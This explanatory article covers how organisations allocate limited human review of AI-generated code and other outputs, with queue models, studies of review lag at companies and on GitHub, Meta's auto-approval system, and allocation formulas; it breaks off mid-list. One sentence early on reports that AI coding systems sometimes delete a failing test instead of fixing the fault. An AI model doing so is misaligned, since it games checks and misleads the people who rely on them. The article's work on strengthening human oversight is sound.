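# Allocating scarce human review of AI-generated code and other outputs

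## What review capacity is and what has to be decided

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before, or soon after, anyone relies on it. The output may be code, a court filing, a label on a medical image or a decision on an insurance claim. The *reviewer* checks the output and can correct, approve or reject it. The *overseer* allocates the checking and is responsible for the result; in a small team, the overseer may also be a reviewer. *Review capacity* is the amount of competent checking the available reviewers can do in a given time. When AI systems produce more than reviewers can competently check, the overseer has to choose which outputs people check and how well.

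### What a reviewer does

In software, most of this checking happens on a *pull request*, a request to add edits to the main version of a project's code. A developer, or an AI coding agent (a system that plans and writes code changes largely on its own), makes the edits in a separate copy and then opens the pull request. According to *About pull requests*, by the code-hosting company GitHub, each pull request holds a description and discussion, the history of the edits, the results of automated tests, and a comparison of old and new code on which reviewers comment line by line. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer can approve the change, reject it, or ask for revisions, which starts another round. An approved change can then be merged into the main version.

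Reviewing code involves more than reading the changed lines. GitHub's *Review AI-generated code* tells reviewers to run the automated tests first, then ask whether the code solves the right problem and fits the project's design. They should also check that any outside software packages the code relies on exist, because AI systems sometimes invent them, and that the AI system has not deleted a failing test instead of fixing the fault.

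The harder cases are changes that pass every test and are still wrong. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* gives the example of a missing permission check on a path that no test reaches. To find such a fault, the reviewer picks the most important path through the new code and follows it from input to output, trying zero, maximum and empty values. The guide allots three minutes of a ten-minute review to this step, but that figure is a rule of thumb from a company that sells coding agents, not a measurement of how long the work takes.

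Reviewing documents takes a different kind of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on patent examination, litigation and peer review, divides the reviewer's time into three parts. The reviewer first works out what kind of statement a passage makes, since a fact has to be true while an inference only has to be plausible. The reviewer then judges the statement, and finally responds, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. Naito argues that a more accurate AI system can reduce only the time spent on judgment, and does so largely because people check less when errors are rare.

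### Why checking stays expensive

An AI system can write a pull request in seconds. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026) says that contributions now take less effort to create but no less effort to review. Its example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers stopped paying outsiders who reported security flaws after a surge of AI-generated reports, each of which took hours to validate.

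The effort of reviewing code does not fall with the effort of producing it, for three reasons. People who write a change themselves usually learn how it works by writing it, whereas a reviewer of AI-written code has to work that out from the text. The reviewer also has knowledge that the AI system lacks, such as past incidents and unwritten operating constraints. And errors that the reviewer misses take up attention later. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) illustrates this with assumed figures. A task takes an hour by hand, and checking an AI draft of it takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases an error is missed and needs repair later. Including repairs, the AI route takes 0.85 hours on average, so it saves nine minutes rather than thirty.

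These points do not hold for every output. Where a mechanical check can establish correctness, checking can take as little effort as producing, and Naito excludes such fields from the argument. The difficulty lies with outputs that need a person's judgment, and there are many of those. By GitHub's count, more than one in five code reviews on its site now involve an agent.

### Four decisions

For each output, the overseer has to decide whether a person reviews it, who that is, at what stage of the work, and how thoroughly. A company policy that "a human reviews all AI-generated code" settles only the first of these, so two teams with the same policy can get very different protection from it.

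One decision is whether a person should review an output at all. *Triage* means sorting outputs before review by how much human attention they should get. *Deferral* means that an AI system passes a case to a person to decide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. But a person or program must estimate the risk before anyone has examined the output. If the estimate is too low, nobody reviews the output that would reveal the mistake.

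An *assignment* specifies **who** reviews each output. Depending on the project, the change's author, a manager or an automated recommender makes it. The strongest expert is not always the right choice, even when available. Kamalı and colleagues point out that teams sometimes pick a reviewer who does not know the code, accepting a weaker check so that knowledge of the code spreads.

Teams have to decide **when** to review. A reviewer can look at a plan before the AI system writes anything, at the finished change before it merges, or at the results once it is in use. For a large agent-written pull request that arrives without a plan, GitHub advises asking for a breakdown before writing any comments. Early review takes little effort and can stop work on a wrong idea, but it cannot catch faults that do not exist yet. Some faults become visible only across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube,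 Langer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report on the spot with a system designer who watches many cases for a slow decline in accuracy.

A reviewer has to decide how deeply to read a change, from skimming it to tracing it step by step. GitHub's guide sets aside the first minute or two of a review for this decision alone, separating narrow documentation edits from changes to the program's logic across many files.

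All four decisions draw on the same hours. Naito writes the limit as

$$V \times L \le C,$$

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose a team has 40 reviewer hours a week and 100 outputs arrive. At half an hour each, the team checks 80 and leaves 20 unchecked; at an hour each, it checks 40 and leaves 60. A claim such as "we can review 80 a week" therefore means little until someone adds how thorough the reviews are. Formal rules exist for dividing the hours, but they need estimates of what each reviewer can do, how soon, and at what price.

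### Expertise, availability and review cost

*Expertise* is how likely a reviewer is to judge a given output correctly. Almost nobody measures this directly, and the usual substitute is the reviewer's past contact with the same files. *MORCoRA* (2024), a method for recommending code clean-ups that people will be able to review, scores a developer on a file by their share of its past edits, giving recent edits more weight. Another recommender, cHRev, uses past reviews. According to *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023), cHRev combines the number of comments a person has made on a file with how often and how recently they reviewed it, then adds up the scores for all the files in a change.

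Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of the Mozilla project by Kononenko and colleagues in which reviewers with more experience of a module were less likely to miss defects. But 54% of the reviews in that study missed bugs that were present in the approved code. Edit and comment counts show only that a reviewer was involved with the code, so a reviewer who approves faulty changes can score as well as one who stops them.

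AI-written code makes edit history an even weaker stand-in for understanding. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that edit history used to indicate understanding because somebody had to think the code through to write it. When an agent writes a module and a person merges it, the record may still name that person, who may have studied the code or merely glanced at it. Wheeler concludes that no reweighting of the edit record can make these measures reliable. This is a position paper without new data, and its conclusion goes further than its argument supports, since a record can lose much of its value and still be better than picking a reviewer at random. People also keep working on agent-written files. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research that tracked 508 such files and found that humans authored 83.2% of all commits (saved sets of edits). Some of those commits may also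 contain AI-written code, so the figure does not settle how well edit history indicates understanding. An overseer would do well to treat edit history as a weak hint when agents wrote most of the code.

*Availability* is how soon a reviewer can start, given other work and open reviews. It is commonly measured by the number of open reviews. Microsoft's WhoDo recommender weights candidates by this number, according to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), a paper from Meta. The paper also cites earlier findings that reviews take longer when reviewers have longer queues. But the count treats a one-line fix and a thousand-line rewrite as equal, and it omits work other than review, so an engineer with no open reviews and a product deadline tomorrow counts as available. The Meta paper adds a record of how many reviews each person was assigned and how many they resigned from, which partly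 reflects their willingness to review.

Some methods combine availability and expertise into one score. *MORCoRA* calls review availability high when reviewers know the files and do not have heavy workloads. A single score is convenient for a program, but an overseer who sees a low one cannot tell whether the reviewer is a busy expert, who may be worth waiting for, or an idle novice, who needs help.

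*Review cost* is the time or money spent on a review, including the other work it displaces. Organisations can log how long a reviewer keeps an output open, or count approvals per hour. Naito proposes estimating review cost in advance by counting features such as a patent application's claims, pages and references. An application with three claims and ten pages takes an examiner far less work than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. Naito describes the resulting score as a proposal that nobody has validated. None of these measures includes the displaced work. A senior engineer who spends an hour reviewing may leave a repair undone, and every other output in her queue has to wait. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the bottleneck is often a small group of senior people or specialists, so an hour of review can displace or delay much more work for one reviewer than for another.

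### Why load matters before reviewers run out of time

A simple queue shows how delay builds up. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose reviews arrive at random, on average *a* a day, and a single reviewer takes them in order and finishes *m* a day when busy. Suppose also that review times vary in the standard "exponential" way, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The mean time from an output's arrival to the end of its review is then

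$$\frac{1}{m-a}\ \text{days}.$$

With *m* = 10, the delay is half a day at eight arrivals a day and two days at 9.5. An increase in arrivals of less than a fifth quadruples the delay and raises the average number of outputs waiting or under review from 4 to 19. At ten arrivals a day or more, the queue grows without limit. The delay rises so sharply below that point because random arrivals bunch together, and a reviewer with almost no slack is still working on one bunch when the next arrives.

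The formula is a special case of a standard result that Bartolucci and Vivo apply to AI-assisted work. In that result the mean wait before a review begins is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m},$$

where ρ = *a*/*m* is the share of time the reviewer is busy and *c*² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Exponential times have *c*² = 1, so the middle factor drops out, and adding the review itself, 1/*m*, gives 1/(*m* − *a*). Now keep eight arrivals a day and the same average review time but raise *c*² to 4. The mean time in the system goes from 0.5 days to 1.1. A stream of mostly trivial outputs with an occasional monster is slower to clear than an even one, and AI-assisted work tends towards that pattern when missed errors return as long repairs.

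An overseer can use the same arithmetic to compare ways of shortening the delay. If 9.5 outputs arrive a day and 1.5 of them skip human review, the delay for the rest falls from two days to half a day. If the reviewer instead checks eleven outputs a day rather than ten, the delay falls to two thirds of a day. The first option lets through any errors in the unchecked outputs, and the second requires more time or skill from someone.

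Unlike the reviewers in this model, real reviewers do not keep a fixed pace. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less often valid. An overseer who tracks only waiting times could see a short queue as a good sign when reviewers have stopped reading closely.

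### What effective review requires of the person

An hour of someone's time adds to review capacity only if that person can find a fault and act on it. In their framework, Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less frequent and less severe. Their term "overseer" includes the people called reviewers here. They say overseers need competence, time and authority.

Competence means noticing the signs of a problem and interpreting them correctly, which takes knowledge of the subject and of how the AI system tends to fail. Even an expert may see no signs of a problem if shown only a final answer without the data behind it. The framework makes the organisation responsible for providing time and clear roles. Authority means permission to stop, override or change what the AI system does, and it does little good unless the person is willing to use it. A productivity target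 that rewards quick acceptance can make people unwilling to intervene even when they have permission. Oversight in the framework's hiring example was also weak because two people held the role, and each might have left the responsibility to the other.

These conditions build on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes their stricter version, in which a person oversees effectively if and only if they have "causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions". That is, the person can change the outcome, knows what is going on, can stay focused on the task, and means to do it properly.

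Gaube and colleagues tried their framework as a planning template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercises exposed gaps in roles and resources but did not test whether organisations that meet the framework's conditions suffer less harm. Such evidence is generally scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the field as mostly conceptual work and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks.

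An organisation can test its own reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slipping outputs with known faults into the normal stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends having people re-examine real past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing their findings with what reviewers catch under their ordinary load. The difference indicates which known kinds of failure reviewers miss in normal working conditions, but it does not cover faults that nobody has yet recognised.

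## Records from companies and open-source projects: how far review lags behind AI output

The sites that host pull requests log when someone opened each one, who commented, who approved it and when it merged. Several groups of researchers have used these logs to study how code review changed after developers adopted AI tools. Nearly all found that developers submitted more code, and those that examined review found that changes waited longer or that fewer got a careful human reading. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they counted different things.

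### Separating AI's effect from other changes

The broadest record comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). Its August 2026 version covers 300 million work events at 718 firms, including coding activity on GitHub, tasks tracked in Jira, and calendar entries. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams' work, supplied the data. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the sample includes more than 700,000 employees and runs from 2021 to March 2026.

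Chen and Stratton used a *staggered difference-in-differences* design, which relies on firms adopting AI at different times. A simple before-and-after comparison would misstate AI's effect, because a firm's output changes for many reasons. Suppose pull requests rise by 30% at a firm after it adopts coding agents, and by 10% over the same months at firms whose use of agents did not change. The design treats the 10% as growth that would have happened anyway and attributes the other 20 percentage points to agents. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the researchers dated each firm's adoption using direct measurements of AI use and the firm's GitHub activity. They dated the adoption of agents separately from that of assistants, which help a person complete code.

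The design assumes that, without AI, the adopting firms would have followed the same trend as the others. That assumption fails if a firm adopts agents in the same month it starts a large new product, and the product's extra pull requests then count as an effect of the agents.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to individual developers at one mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after they first used an AI tool, and estimated the general trend from colleagues whose AI use did not change in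 those months.

### How much more code arrives

UA.News reports that after agents arrived, firms in Chen and Stratton's sample produced on average 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. The increase looks far larger at the company in the other study, where the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

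That difference is much smaller in closer comparisons. The factor of 2.09 is a raw before-and-after figure that includes whatever else changed at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, the factor fell to 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, give average increases of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice, as this one did. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and, by one estimate, had doubled after nine months. Still, the two stricter estimates put the company close to Chen and Stratton's average firm.

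The company was also an unusually good place to try AI tools, with no cap on what developers could spend, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. Its spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

Counting pull requests leaves out their length, and the median pull request at this company grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Size grew even more at Meta, where engineers call a proposed change a *diff*. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per diff merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year, while diffs per developer rose by 51%. The paper attributes over 80% of the growth to agents. If both figures described the same set of diffs, each developer would be sending reviewers about three times as much code as a year earlier.

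Agent-written pull requests were spread much less evenly across open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 such pull requests on GitHub from May to July 2025. The median project received one or two in those three months. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2, but a few very heavy users drove up that average. Only 25 projects in the sample generated agent pull requests at the pace of a working developer.

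That was over a year ago, and some projects have since had far more to deal with. Ronacher (2026) wrote in *The Final Bottleneck* in February that one of them, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Many of these may be proposals that nobody would want to merge, however much time the reviewers had.

### How much longer it waits

In Chen and Stratton's sample, the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49% after firms adopted agents. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the change in days, from 7.03 to 10.48. Reading takes up only part of that time. The rest includes waiting in a queue, revisions by the author, and periods when everyone is busy with other work.

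Revisions probably account for some of the increase. The share of pull requests for which reviewers required changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. Chen and Stratton allow for this in their model of software production, where AI affects both how much code arrives and how good it is. More reviewers will shorten the wait if code is held up because reviewers are busy, but if it keeps going back for repair, an overseer may gain more by getting authors to check agents' work before they submit it.

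These figures suggest that the number of pull requests was only part of the problem. The share of employees who review code rose by 14%, according to UA.News, and the researchers found no significant change in total employment, so 23% more pull requests meant only about 8% more for each reviewer. An increase that small can cause a long delay if reviewers were already close to their limit, as the queue formula in the previous section shows. Heavier revision could cause the same delay even if reviewers had time to spare. In either case, the average number of pull requests open at any moment would have risen by about 83%, because it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each stays open.

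He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written pull requests waited about 15% longer for a first human review and then took about 20% longer to merge. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

This comparison probably misses much of the delay that AI caused. If AI-written code fills the review queue, pull requests written by hand wait longer too, and a comparison within the month measures only the difference between the two kinds. Chen and Stratton compare whole firms over time, so their 49% includes the delay to everybody's work.

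A much larger figure comes from LinearB, which sells tools for managing AI-assisted development. In its data on 2.7 million pull requests at 253 organisations, agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. ETN mentions no adjustment for size or author. It gives a plausible reason for the wait: a change an agent submits on its own may have no clear owner to see it through review. At the company with the mandate, AI-written pull requests came from the accounts of individual developers, who could presumably chase a colleague for an answer. An overseer facing long waits for agents' code could therefore start by giving every such change a named owner, which costs less than hiring reviewers, although these records don't show whether that works.

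Meta's record is the vaguest on this point. Adams and colleagues write that the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is falling and that some large groups had thousands waiting, but they give no percentage for either year, so the size of the lag at Meta is unknown. The direction matches the other studies.

### Where the extra work went

Total pull requests at He and colleagues' company rose to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, because more people were contributing and each contributed more. The number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote at least one comment on 21%, down from about 39%.

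The table combines the rounded percentages with the growth in volume to give counts per 100 pull requests that the company opened in early 2025.

| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number merged or closed with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Three a month may be close to what a typical reviewer there can manage alongside other work, but it could also be habit, and the logs don't show which.

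The records also don't show how carefully a reviewer read a change before approving it without comment. The reviewer might have traced the change for half an hour and found nothing wrong. When approvals without comment double and reviews with comments stay level, hurried reading is the more likely explanation, but a survey or direct observation would be needed to confirm it.

At the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge at the worst point in 2025, and that threshold later fell. For merged pull requests with a human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because a smaller share of the code went through careful review, which remained slower than at the start.

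On GitHub, one person often does all the human work on an agent-written pull request. Raida and Hou found that in 78.9% of these pull requests, one developer both reviewed and edited the agent's code. The share rises to close to nine in ten when it includes pull requests that one person reviewed without editing. Even small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests mostly kept to one reviewer. When that reviewer also wrote the prompt, nobody with a fresh view of the problem looks at the result.

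Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. These similar rates don't rule out a benefit from a second reviewer, because single developers mostly used agents for new features while groups mostly worked on repairs. Help Net Security also notes that the data do not include later bug fixes or reversals.

### What happened when AI reviewers joined

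Companies have also tried to increase their review capacity with AI. By March 2026, 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's sample used some AI tool for code review. But agents left only 23.3% of all review comments, and at most of these firms AI supplemented human reviewers.

AI review spread much further at the company studied by He and colleagues, from about 19% of pull requests at the start of the period to 84% at the end. Within months of the mandate, AI was reviewing a larger share of pull requests than humans were. Human coverage fell over the same period, so the researchers conclude that AI review replaced part of the human review. Late in the period, the company also began to let some pull requests through on AI review and automatic approval.

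Meta built the most explicit system for deciding which changes can skip human review. RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) puts diffs through a series of filters, and a diff that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer. One set of rules covers where the diff came from and what it touches, and excludes, for example, open-source code and code subject to financial reporting law. Each type of task that Meta's code-writing agent performs must also have had no production incidents and few reversals over the previous 60 days.

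A statistical model then estimates how likely the diff is to cause a production incident. The safest 50% of diffs from agent tasks with a good safety record can go on to the next check, as can the safest 20% from other AI sources and, by default, the safest 5% of those written by people. Next, a language model reads the change. It must report confidence of at least eight out of ten and find no warning sign such as a logic error or a security flaw. Approved agent diffs merge after a delay in which a person can still reject them. Simple rewrites that follow a fixed rule skip the language model check because engineers have already approved the rule.

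RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. Engineers later reversed the diffs it merged at a third of the rate for other diffs, and those diffs caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues also claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff "by over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. Perhaps they mean that human-reviewed diffs took more than three or four times as long. The median time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review was only 35% lower.

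RADAR's incident rate is low partly because it selects its own diffs. In the paper's example, the risk model flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% contain the remaining 40%, so an unflagged diff is less than a thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as a flagged one, even before review. This sorting alone produces much of the difference in incident rates, and RADAR also sorts by several other criteria. Its record shows that Meta can identify a large class of changes that rarely go wrong, which is valuable, but not that the AI reviewer reads those changes as well as a person would.

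It is also unclear whether RADAR achieved its purpose of giving human reviewers time for harder work. The results don't include how quickly people now get to the remaining diffs or how many faults they catch in them.

### Whether more code became more software

If review holds code back, the amount of finished software should grow more slowly than the amount of code, and two large datasets fit that pattern. In Chen and Stratton's sample, teams produced more code but did not close tasks or complete larger features statistically significantly faster. The tasks did not become bigger or more complex either, so teams were not packing more work into each one. There may still have been a modest gain that the data could not distinguish from chance.

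*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who did not. By the time adopters had moved on to autonomous agents, their commits were up 180%, the number of projects they worked on was up 50%, and their releases were up 30%. Review can explain only part of why releases grew so much less than commits. The largest drop in growth is between commits and projects, and agents that commit more often would produce that drop even if nobody reviewed the code.

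One objection to this account is that the delay comes from release schedules rather than review. Many teams release software in batches, every two weeks or every quarter, and a change that merges early waits for the next batch. Faster review would then only move the waiting from before the merge to after it, and the solution would be to release smaller batches more often. Companies that sell deployment software have a commercial interest in this explanation, as sellers of review tools do in the opposite one.

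Batching could explain why the number of releases barely changes. A team that releases every second Friday makes 26 releases a year, no matter how much code each one contains. A count of releases is therefore a poor measure of finished software, and the 30% figure in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* may understate the gain.

The objection explains less of Chen and Stratton's other results. They measure review time only until a pull request merges, before any wait for release, so batching cannot directly account for the extra 49%. It might indirectly, if reviewers put off their reading until a release is near, but that would not explain why they required changes nearly twice as often. A fixed schedule also delays finished tasks without reducing how many a team finishes in a year. To hold down completed work month after month, the release process would need a limit of its own, such as a testing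 team that can handle only so much per batch. Some firms surely have such a limit, and an overseer can check for one by comparing how long changes wait before and after merging.

### The case for ending human code review

Some of these results can also support a more radical proposal, that people stop reading code at all. Human reviewers are slow, and in the Mozilla study described earlier, more than half of the reviews missed bugs in the code they approved. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment even before the mandate. An AI reviewer can read every change as soon as it arrives. And when the company let human review coverage fall by 21 percentage points, there was no obvious harm. On this argument, people should spend their time writing specifications, building automated tests and monitoring the running system, where each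 hour does more good.

On quality, He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undo earlier changes (*reverts*) declined slightly. AI-written pull requests merged about as often as others by the same author, although the company's overall merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. In the week after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so authors seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

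These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were looking for faults. The study ended in April 2026, so it could not detect code that works today but is hard to change next year. The company also kept human review for two thirds of its pull requests and may have exempted the safer ones, so its experience gives little support for ending human review entirely.

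Chen and Stratton's findings, however, suggest that agents' code still needs inspection, since reviewers required changes nearly twice as often after agents arrived. Some of those requests may concern style, but it is unlikely that all do. Jellyfish, describing a preliminary version of the study with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. If that refers to merged code, the two findings are consistent, because quality would hold up if reviewers sent back the bad changes before they merged.

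Review also has benefits that fault counts don't measure. Adams and colleagues, who built a system to replace some of it, call review a primary means of coordination at Meta because it keeps engineers aware of each other's changes to a shared codebase. Ronacher reports hearing from more and more people who no longer know what code is in their own projects. A company could be losing that knowledge for a long time before a serious failure revealed the loss.

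The records give decent support to a narrower policy. A company can probably stop asking people to read every change of a given type if that type has a long clean history, mistakes are easy to reverse, and someone monitors the results. Routine changes that reviewers already approve without comment are the natural place to start, since reviewing them takes up attention and may add little protection. The case is much weaker for changes to important logic, for security, and for any kind of code that agents have only recently begun to write.

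### What the logs cannot show about causes

Comparisons between people who use AI and people who do not are especially unreliable. LinearB found that developers who used AI on at least three quarters of their coding days merged 96% more pull requests per week than a year earlier, while those who did not use it merged 3.6% fewer. ETN rightly warns that this does not prove AI caused the whole difference. At He and colleagues' company, early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before they started using AI.

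Following the same people over time removes that problem but leaves others. He and colleagues tried to find out whether developers gained from better AI models or from growing experience with the tools. They estimated the jump in output at each of three model releases, then repeated the test as if a model had also been released in August 2025, when none was. The estimated jump was as large as those at the real releases. Developers were using AI more every month, so almost any date would have looked like a turning point, and the researchers concluded that they could not separate the two causes.

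The figures on review have weaker support than those on output. He and colleagues had a comparison group of developers who never took up the tools, but everyone at the company shared the same pool of reviewers and the same review rules. They therefore describe the fall in human coverage without claiming a cause. The mandate, the new AI reviewers, the growth in volume and changes in policy all came within the same few months, and the company might have cut back on human review for other reasons.

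An overseer most needs to know how a particular change would have turned out if someone else, or nobody, had reviewed it. Companies skip human review for changes that look safe, so the outcomes of skipped and reviewed changes are not comparable. A company could measure the effect of skipping review by sending a random half of the changes that already qualify for automatic approval to human reviewers, then counting the faults that get through in each half. Meta has run live trials of how it assigns reviewers, so experiments on working engineers are feasible.

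## Mathematical models: how much human review each output should get

How an overseer should divide review hours depends on what the reviews are for. A company may want to measure how often its AI system is wrong on each kind of work, for example to decide what it can stop checking, or it may want to stop bad outputs before they do damage. The same reviewers can serve both goals.

### Measuring accuracy and stopping errors

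Suppose an AI system writes two kinds of code change, new features and changes to access permissions, and gets 20% of the features and 1% of the permission changes wrong. The overseer does not yet know these error rates. To measure them, people should mostly review features. Some features pass and some fail, so it takes many reviews to estimate their error rate. Permission changes nearly always pass, so a small sample gives a fair estimate. A small sample would also give a fair estimate if the AI system got 99% of permission changes wrong, but reviewing so few would stop almost none of the errors.

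To stop errors, the overseer needs to know how much harm each review can prevent. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *h* the harm if it goes out uncorrected, *r* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* the review cost. On average a review prevents *p* × *h* × *r* of harm, so the harm it prevents per unit of cost is

$$\frac{p\,h\,r}{c}.$$

The overseer ranks outputs by this figure, and people review them from the top until the hours run out. If the estimates are right, no other selection prevents more harm in the same hours, because anything further down the list prevents less harm per hour. The formula leaves out the good outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. It also treats *r* as fixed, although tired reviewers catch less.

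In the example, suppose that errors in both kinds of change do equal harm, that both kinds take the same time to review, and that reviewers catch 70% of errors. Reviewing a feature then stops 0.14 errors on average, and reviewing a permission change stops 0.007. If at least 100 features are waiting and there is time for 100 reviews, all the reviews should go to features, where they stop 14 errors. Giving 80 to features and 20 to permission changes would stop about 11. But a wrong permission change can do far more damage than a wrong feature, and if it does more than twenty times as much, permission changes should come first. Estimates of harm are usually rough, so an overseer should check how close the ranking is to reversing before moving all reviewers to one kind of work.

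Ranking helps most when a few outputs carry most of the risk. In the earlier example of Meta's risk model, people reviewing the flagged tenth of changes would see six times as many incident-causing changes as they would in a random tenth.

### The Neyman rule

The rule for measurement goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who worked out in 1934 how to divide a survey sample among groups of people. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) uses a version that accounts for cost to decide where people should check AI predictions.

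The rule needs a measure of how much review results vary within a class of outputs. Call their standard deviation the *error spread*, *s*. If reviewers record 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, *s* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.4 for the features and about 0.1 for the permission changes. After *n* reviews of randomly chosen outputs, the estimated error rate has a variance of *s*²/*n*. With an importance weight *w* and a cost *c* for each class *q*, and a total budget *B*, the overseer wants to

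$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_q \frac{w_q s_q^2}{n_q} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_q c_q n_q \le B.$$

One more review in a class reduces its term by about *ws*²/*n*² and costs *c*. At the best division, the reduction per unit of cost, *ws*²/(*cn*²), is the same in every class, because otherwise the overseer could gain by moving money from one class to another. Solving for *n* gives

$$n_q \propto s_q\sqrt{\frac{w_q}{c_q}}.$$

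Importance is under the square root here because Ye and colleagues apply their weights to squared errors. Often the overseer wants a single error rate for all the AI system's work, and a class matters in proportion to its share *v* of the outputs. Its squared error then has weight *v*², and the rule becomes

$$n_q \propto \frac{v_q s_q}{\sqrt{c_q}},$$

that is, importance times error spread, divided by the square root of cost.

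If features have a spread of 0.4 and permission changes have a spread of 0.1, and both classes have the same importance and cost, the best split of 100 reviews is 80 for features and 20 for permission changes. The two variances then add up to 0.16/80 + 0.01/20 = 0.0025. Fifty reviews each would give 0.0034, and an even split would need 136 reviews to reach 0.0025. Giving every class the same number of reviews, called *uniform allocation*, is best when the classes have the same spread, importance and cost.

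If a feature takes four times as long to review as a permission change, the ratio of feature reviews to permission-change reviews falls from 4:1 to 2:1. If a permission change takes one hour, 100 hours cover about 22 features and 11 permission changes. Features then take up 89 of those hours, up from 80 when both kinds of change took equally long to review. So a class that takes longer to review gets fewer reviews but a larger share of the time.

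The square root comes from diminishing returns in estimation. The tenth review of a class improves an estimate much more than the hundredth, so it is better to spread reviews across classes. When the goal is to catch errors, returns don't diminish while similar outputs are still waiting, so the hundredth review of a feature is as likely to find a fault as the tenth. The ranking rule therefore divides by the full cost and can give every review to one class.

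### Learning the spreads while spending the budget

Ye and colleagues estimate the error spreads from the same human checks that the overseer is trying to allocate, because an overseer who already knew the spreads would have little need to measure error rates.

In their setting, a company wants the average human answer to each of many questions, such as how customers would rate a product. It has AI predictions for a large number of people and can pay for a limited number of human answers, or *labels*. For each question, the estimate combines the average AI prediction over the large group with a correction from the people who have both a human answer *Y* and an AI prediction *Ŷ*:

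$$\lambda \times (\text{average } \hat Y \text{ in the large group}) + \text{average of } (Y-\lambda \hat Y)\text{ among labelled people}.$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the estimate relies on the AI system. The variance of *Y* − *λŶ* at the best λ replaces *s*² in the Neyman rule. This variance is small when the AI predictions closely follow the human answers. A constant bias in the predictions does not increase it, because the correction removes the bias.

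The policy works as follows.

1. Collect a few labels for every question (three in the tests), each paired with the AI prediction for the same person.
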